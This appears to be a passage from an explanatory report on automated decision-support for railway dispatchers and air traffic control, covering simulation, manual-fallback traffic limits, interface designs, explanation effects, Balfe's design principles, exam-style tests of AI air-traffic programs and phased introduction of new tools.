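The first five minutes of slack cut a train's average delay by 2 minutes, and the third five cut it by only half a minute. A planner with 10 minutes to share between two such trains should give each of them five. Their average delays then add up to 4.8 minutes, compared with 5.4 if one train gets all 10. An optimiser can make the same choice only if its data include the late arrivals.

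On a real network one train's delay affects others, so planners have to simulate the whole network. The program draws a delay for each train from past records, runs the whole day, and repeats this hundreds of times for each candidate plan. Planners can then simulate a closed platform, five drivers off sick or a frozen data feed, and see which plan performs best.

Computers can run such tests quickly. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a simulator for testing AI air traffic controllers that runs about 50 times faster than real time for a single sector. At that speed, 1,000 half-hour exercises take 10 hours. The simulator generates exercises with different traffic, weather and conflicts between aircraft. It does not test timetables, but a timetable simulator could vary conditions in the same way.

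The simulation must also include the staff, with a limit on how many rosters schedulers can repair at once. Without that limit, it would have missed the problem that overwhelmed Southwest in 2022.

### Limiting traffic to what people could take over

When automation fails, managers can hold vehicles that have not left, but people have to handle those already on the way. A traffic limit set in advance can ensure that there are never more of those vehicles than people can handle.

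Let $H$ be the number of aircraft an hour that staff can handle by hand, and $u$ the share of the next hour's traffic that nobody can hold back. If $N$ aircraft an hour are scheduled, staff can cope when

$$uN \le H, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \le \frac{H}{u}$$

In the invented sector described earlier, the controller could handle 40 aircraft an hour with automation and 22 without. If 70% of the next hour's flights are already in the air, the limit is 22/0.7, or 31 aircraft an hour. The sector would lose nearly a quarter of its capacity every day to protect against a rare failure.

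Raising $H$ may be cheaper. If a second controller on call could lift it to 30, the limit would be 42 and the sector could stay at 40. In 2023 NATS had seven terminals for typing in flight plans at its Swanwick centre. Its other centre, Prestwick, also had terminals, but according to the Civil Aviation Authority's review, staff there had not learned to enter complete plans. Staff could enter sixty plans an hour on the seven terminals, at about seven minutes per plan, so doubling the terminals and trained staff would have raised the rate to only 120 an hour. More staff would have helped, but NATS would still have had to restrict traffic.

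The share $u$ is also partly outside a country's control. NATS could restrict departures from the EU, Scandinavia and neighbouring regions, but not flights from farther away.

A railway can lose the ability to fall back on manual routing without noticing. Golightly and Dadashi point out in *How do principles for human-centred automation apply to Disruption Management Decision Support?* that some workstations and timetables depend on the efficiency expected from automation. If a signaller switches off the automation because it works badly, the service may no longer be feasible. Before enlarging a signaller's area, a railway should therefore run a drill to measure how many trains she can route by hand.

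### One plan, several plans or a critic

A tool that proposes one plan is the quickest to use because the dispatcher only has to decide whether the plan is acceptable. But she has nothing to compare it with, and the 1994 flight re-planning experiment suggests that a poor proposal shown early can bias people towards it. She also gets no practice in making plans, only in judging them.

Another design, used by the electricity network tool GridOptions, presents several plans with reasons for and against each. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, GridOptions was the first AI-based decision-support tool to go into use in the control room of a company that runs a high-voltage grid. It searches for options that score well on several objectives but differ from one another. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that offering such options uses operators' expertise and makes them less likely to rely on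 the tool too much or too little. This is plausible because operators have to compare the options before choosing, but the tool's use in a control room does not prove it. The options may also share a fault. If the model leaves out crews, every plan may strand the same driver, and the operator will not find this problem among the listed reasons.

A critic leaves the planning to the dispatcher and then tests her plan. It might warn her that train 412 will reach platform 3 while the platform is closed, or that a different order would save 14 minutes. Mussi and colleagues list a version of this, an assistant that validates people's suggestions, among the designs that railways are exploring. The dispatcher practises the whole task, and she already has a plan if the software stops. But she may take the absence of a warning as proof that her plan is sound. Of the three designs, this one has the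 weakest evidence in transport, and that evidence is mostly reasoning. In the 1994 experiment, some pilots who drew their own routes chose slow ones. A critic might have pointed this out, but the experimenters did not test one.

In the following comparison, the times are invented.

| | One plan | Several plans | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the dispatcher checks | whether to accept the plan | which plan is best | whether the criticisms are right |
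| Time per conflict | 3 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 minutes to plan, 1 to read |
| Conflicts per hour | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Practice | judging | comparing | planning |

A railway could use the critic in quiet periods and single proposals in busy ones. Pilots seem to want something similar. *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems* (Balfe, 2010) cites a study in which pilots strongly preferred automation that asked for their consent, but under high workload preferred it to act unless they objected. But switching in this way would give the dispatcher the least help with checking when conditions were hardest.

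The screen should also show how long the dispatcher has to decide. Grid operators use a "last time to decide", which Mussi and colleagues define as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If two trains will meet at a junction at 10:30 and rerouting one takes 12 minutes, the dispatcher has until 10:18 to decide. If the list of recommendations were sorted by this time, she could see which one to check first.

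### When an explanation makes matters worse

One objection to showing reasons is that a fluent explanation may persuade people to accept a bad plan. In a hypothetical trial, dispatchers receive 90 good recommendations and 10 bad ones. Accepting a bad one adds 60 minutes of delay, and rejecting a good one adds 5.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations accepted | 63 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
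| Bad recommendations accepted | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Correct decisions | 69 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
| Delay from wrong decisions | 375 minutes | 465 minutes |

The dispatchers make more correct decisions when they see explanations, but they also cause more delay. A company that measured only how often staff agreed with the tool, or how often they were right, would conclude that the explanations worked.

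The objection is a good reason to test explanations with bad recommendations, but it applies to some explanations more than others. "This plan has the lowest total delay" gives a dispatcher nothing to check, whereas "This plan holds train 412 for four minutes, ignores crews and uses freight positions from 09:41" shows her what to check. Mussi and colleagues think simple explanations often fail because they require blind trust, and would instead let operators explore the system. For example, a dispatcher could raise the weight given to a late connection and see whether the plan changes. This takes time, so she would mostly have to do it in training.

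### Twelve principles from British signalling

Nora Balfe and her colleagues developed their design principles while studying automatic route setting (ARS). For *Development of design principles for automated systems in transport control* (2011), they interviewed 10 users. Most poorly understood what the software would do next, but had found largely successful ways of coping with it. The researchers based the principles on these interviews and on recommendations from earlier literature. The principles appear here as Balfe's thesis defines them, with examples for a dispatching tool.

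| Principle | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | It works consistently | The same traffic produces the same plan |
| Competent | It does the task correctly with the data it has | No train goes to a platform marked as closed |
| Visible | The operator has all the information a decision needs | Actual train positions stay on the screen |
| Observable | It gives immediate feedback on what it is doing | A mark shows which trains the software is holding |
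| Understandable | Its decisions make sense in the current situation | Each change names the conflict it resolves |
| Directable | The operator can steer it easily | One command closes a platform to the software |
| Robust | It also works in abnormal conditions | It still helps after a breakdown |
| Accountable | The operator is responsible and in charge | She can reject any plan |
| Error resistant | It makes mistakes difficult | Similar commands have clearly different names |
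| Error tolerant | It limits the effects of mistakes | She can undo a change |
| Proactive control | It helps the operator plan ahead | A forecast shows the next half-hour |
| Skill degradation | It includes a way to guard against lost skill | She can practise on a simulator |

Distinguishing a reliable program from a competent one is useful in an investigation, because a program can reliably make the same wrong decision every morning. ARS improved performance in Balfe's experiment, but the signallers she interviewed reported poor planning data and poor decisions during disruption. ARS was also hard to work with because it gave them little feedback and few ways to direct it.

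For *Understanding is key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson observed experienced operators in four signalling centres for 90 minutes at a time. Their observations are better evidence of how people use automation at work than a laboratory task would be, but they do not show what would happen if the software followed the twelve principles. To find that out, a railway would have to compare versions of the same tool, for example with and without better feedback. Until someone does, it is hard to say which principle matters most.

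Golightly and Dadashi applied ten of them to tools for managing disruption. They concluded that controllers must be able to see the reasoning behind each option and change the settings repeatedly as an incident develops. They also warned that staff may disregard a tool they use only in emergencies, because they do not know it well. A railway should therefore give dispatchers the same tool for a four-minute delay as for a blocked line.

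### European research on AI in control rooms

AI4REALNET, a project with EU and Swiss funding, develops AI for railways, air traffic and power grids. Its partners include Deutsche Bahn, SBB, NAV Portugal and the grid operators RTE and TenneT. Leyli-abadi and colleagues report that the project found operators in all three fields face similar decisions, and that the similarity is closest between railways and air traffic.

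In the framework, software can support a person's thinking by explaining its advice, letting her explore alternatives, prompting her to reflect, or showing her patterns in her own decisions. The last of these, called mirroring, might show a dispatcher that she nearly always favours expresses. This could help her learn and might also help a supervisor choose her next exercise.

Mussi and colleagues describe an assistant for the supervisors who split and merge airspace sectors. It would display possible sector layouts on a map and learn from the supervisors' choices. Depending on the level of automation, supervisors would adjust its suggestions, approve them, or only review changes afterward. According to an assessment of the planned uses, the systems need fault tolerance, clear notifications and a way to return to manual control.

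Both papers set out designs and requirements rather than experiments, so they cannot show that supervisors with such an assistant catch more errors or keep their skills longer. Mussi and colleagues acknowledge that there are few working examples of people and AI learning from each other, and that it is still unclear how far people can oversee these systems.

### Two AI controllers take a trainee's exam

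A British project has tested whether software can do a controller's basic work. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, adapted the five-month course that NATS gives new trainees. They tested two programs built without machine learning. Hawk follows rules based on interviews with experts, and Falcon is an optimiser that adjusts each aircraft's planned route and height.

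Each program controlled traffic in a fictional sector for three half-hour exercises that its developers had not seen. Instructors wrote a report on each run, and a certified assessor gave the final grades.

| Program | Date of test | Areas good enough to pass | Areas not good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | January 2025 | coordination | safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk | January 2025 | none | all four |
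| Hawk, after revision | August 2025 | coordination, planning and controlling | safety |

A candidate has to pass in every area, so both programs failed. Yet in the comments on safety, the assessor recorded no case in which aircraft came closer than the rules allow. Trainees must also give instructions that keep aircraft safe even if the controller says nothing further, a pilot reacts late or the wind changes. Hawk failed to do this six times and gave one unsafe instruction. A program that counted only how often aircraft came too close would have missed these faults.

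The grades are reasonably trustworthy. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs by programs and human trainees. Their agreement was 0.64, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. This is far better than chance, but someone could still reasonably dispute a single grade. The instructors were as consistent about the programs as about the trainees.

Hawk's improvement is harder to interpret because its developers revised it after reading the examiners' comments on the first round. If the second round used the same exercises, it was not a fully independent test.

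The test can reveal faults that a person working with the tool would have to catch. Hawk's routes looked more like the methods that controllers learn than Falcon's highly optimised routes did, so a controller might find Hawk's mistakes sooner, but nobody tested this.

Despite the words "human-in-the-loop", people only graded the programs, and no controller worked alongside them. The programs sent instructions directly to the simulator, and Carvell and colleagues left communication and human factors out of the assessment. The results therefore cannot show whether a controller would notice an unsafe instruction, how much work supervising Hawk would take, or how quickly they could take over from it. To find out, researchers could have controllers approve Hawk's instructions in the same exercises and count how many unsafe ones the controllers stop.

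### Bringing a tool into service

In parallel running, the new software receives live data and makes plans that nobody follows, while staff carry on with the old system. Planners can then compare the two sets of plans. If the new software makes $n$ plans without a serious error, and errors occur independently, planners can be 95% confident that its true rate of serious errors is below about $3/n$. Showing that it makes fewer than one serious error in 10,000 plans therefore takes about 30,000 plans without one, or 60 days at 500 plans a day.

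This only holds for the same software in similar conditions. Sixty calm days provide little evidence of how the software will perform in a storm, and the count has to start again after a major rewrite, such as the 2021 rewrite of NATS's flight-plan processor. Parallel running also cannot show how staff will treat the advice, since nobody acts on it. Testing that requires a simulator trial, followed by a small live trial.

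Managers should write down before the trial what would justify expansion, which the FAA has not publicly done for SMART. For a dispatching tool, the conditions might be:

- Dispatchers catch at least 90% of planted bad recommendations, at the rate expected on a disrupted day.
- The trial has included at least ten days of serious disruption.
- A shift has run the permitted traffic by hand after an unannounced shutdown of the tool.

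Planting more errors makes it less likely that dispatchers will reach the 90% target by luck. Dispatchers who catch 80% of errors on average would reach it about one time in five with 20 planted errors, but less than 1% of the time with 100.

Operators should help design a scheduling tool well before its trial, because they know what the model leaves out. In Louisville, the coordinators who might have spotted missing schools did not see the routes until a few weeks before term. Carvell and colleagues, by contrast, held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to decide what their test should cover. People who helped design a tool may be the most forgiving of it, so others should test it.

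Finally, the railway needs to be able to return to the old system. It should keep the old computers and make sure they can read the timetable changes made since the switch. Staff should rehearse the return on a quiet day, with current data, and time it. They should repeat the rehearsal for as long as the old system is the official fallback, because newly hired dispatchers will never have used it.
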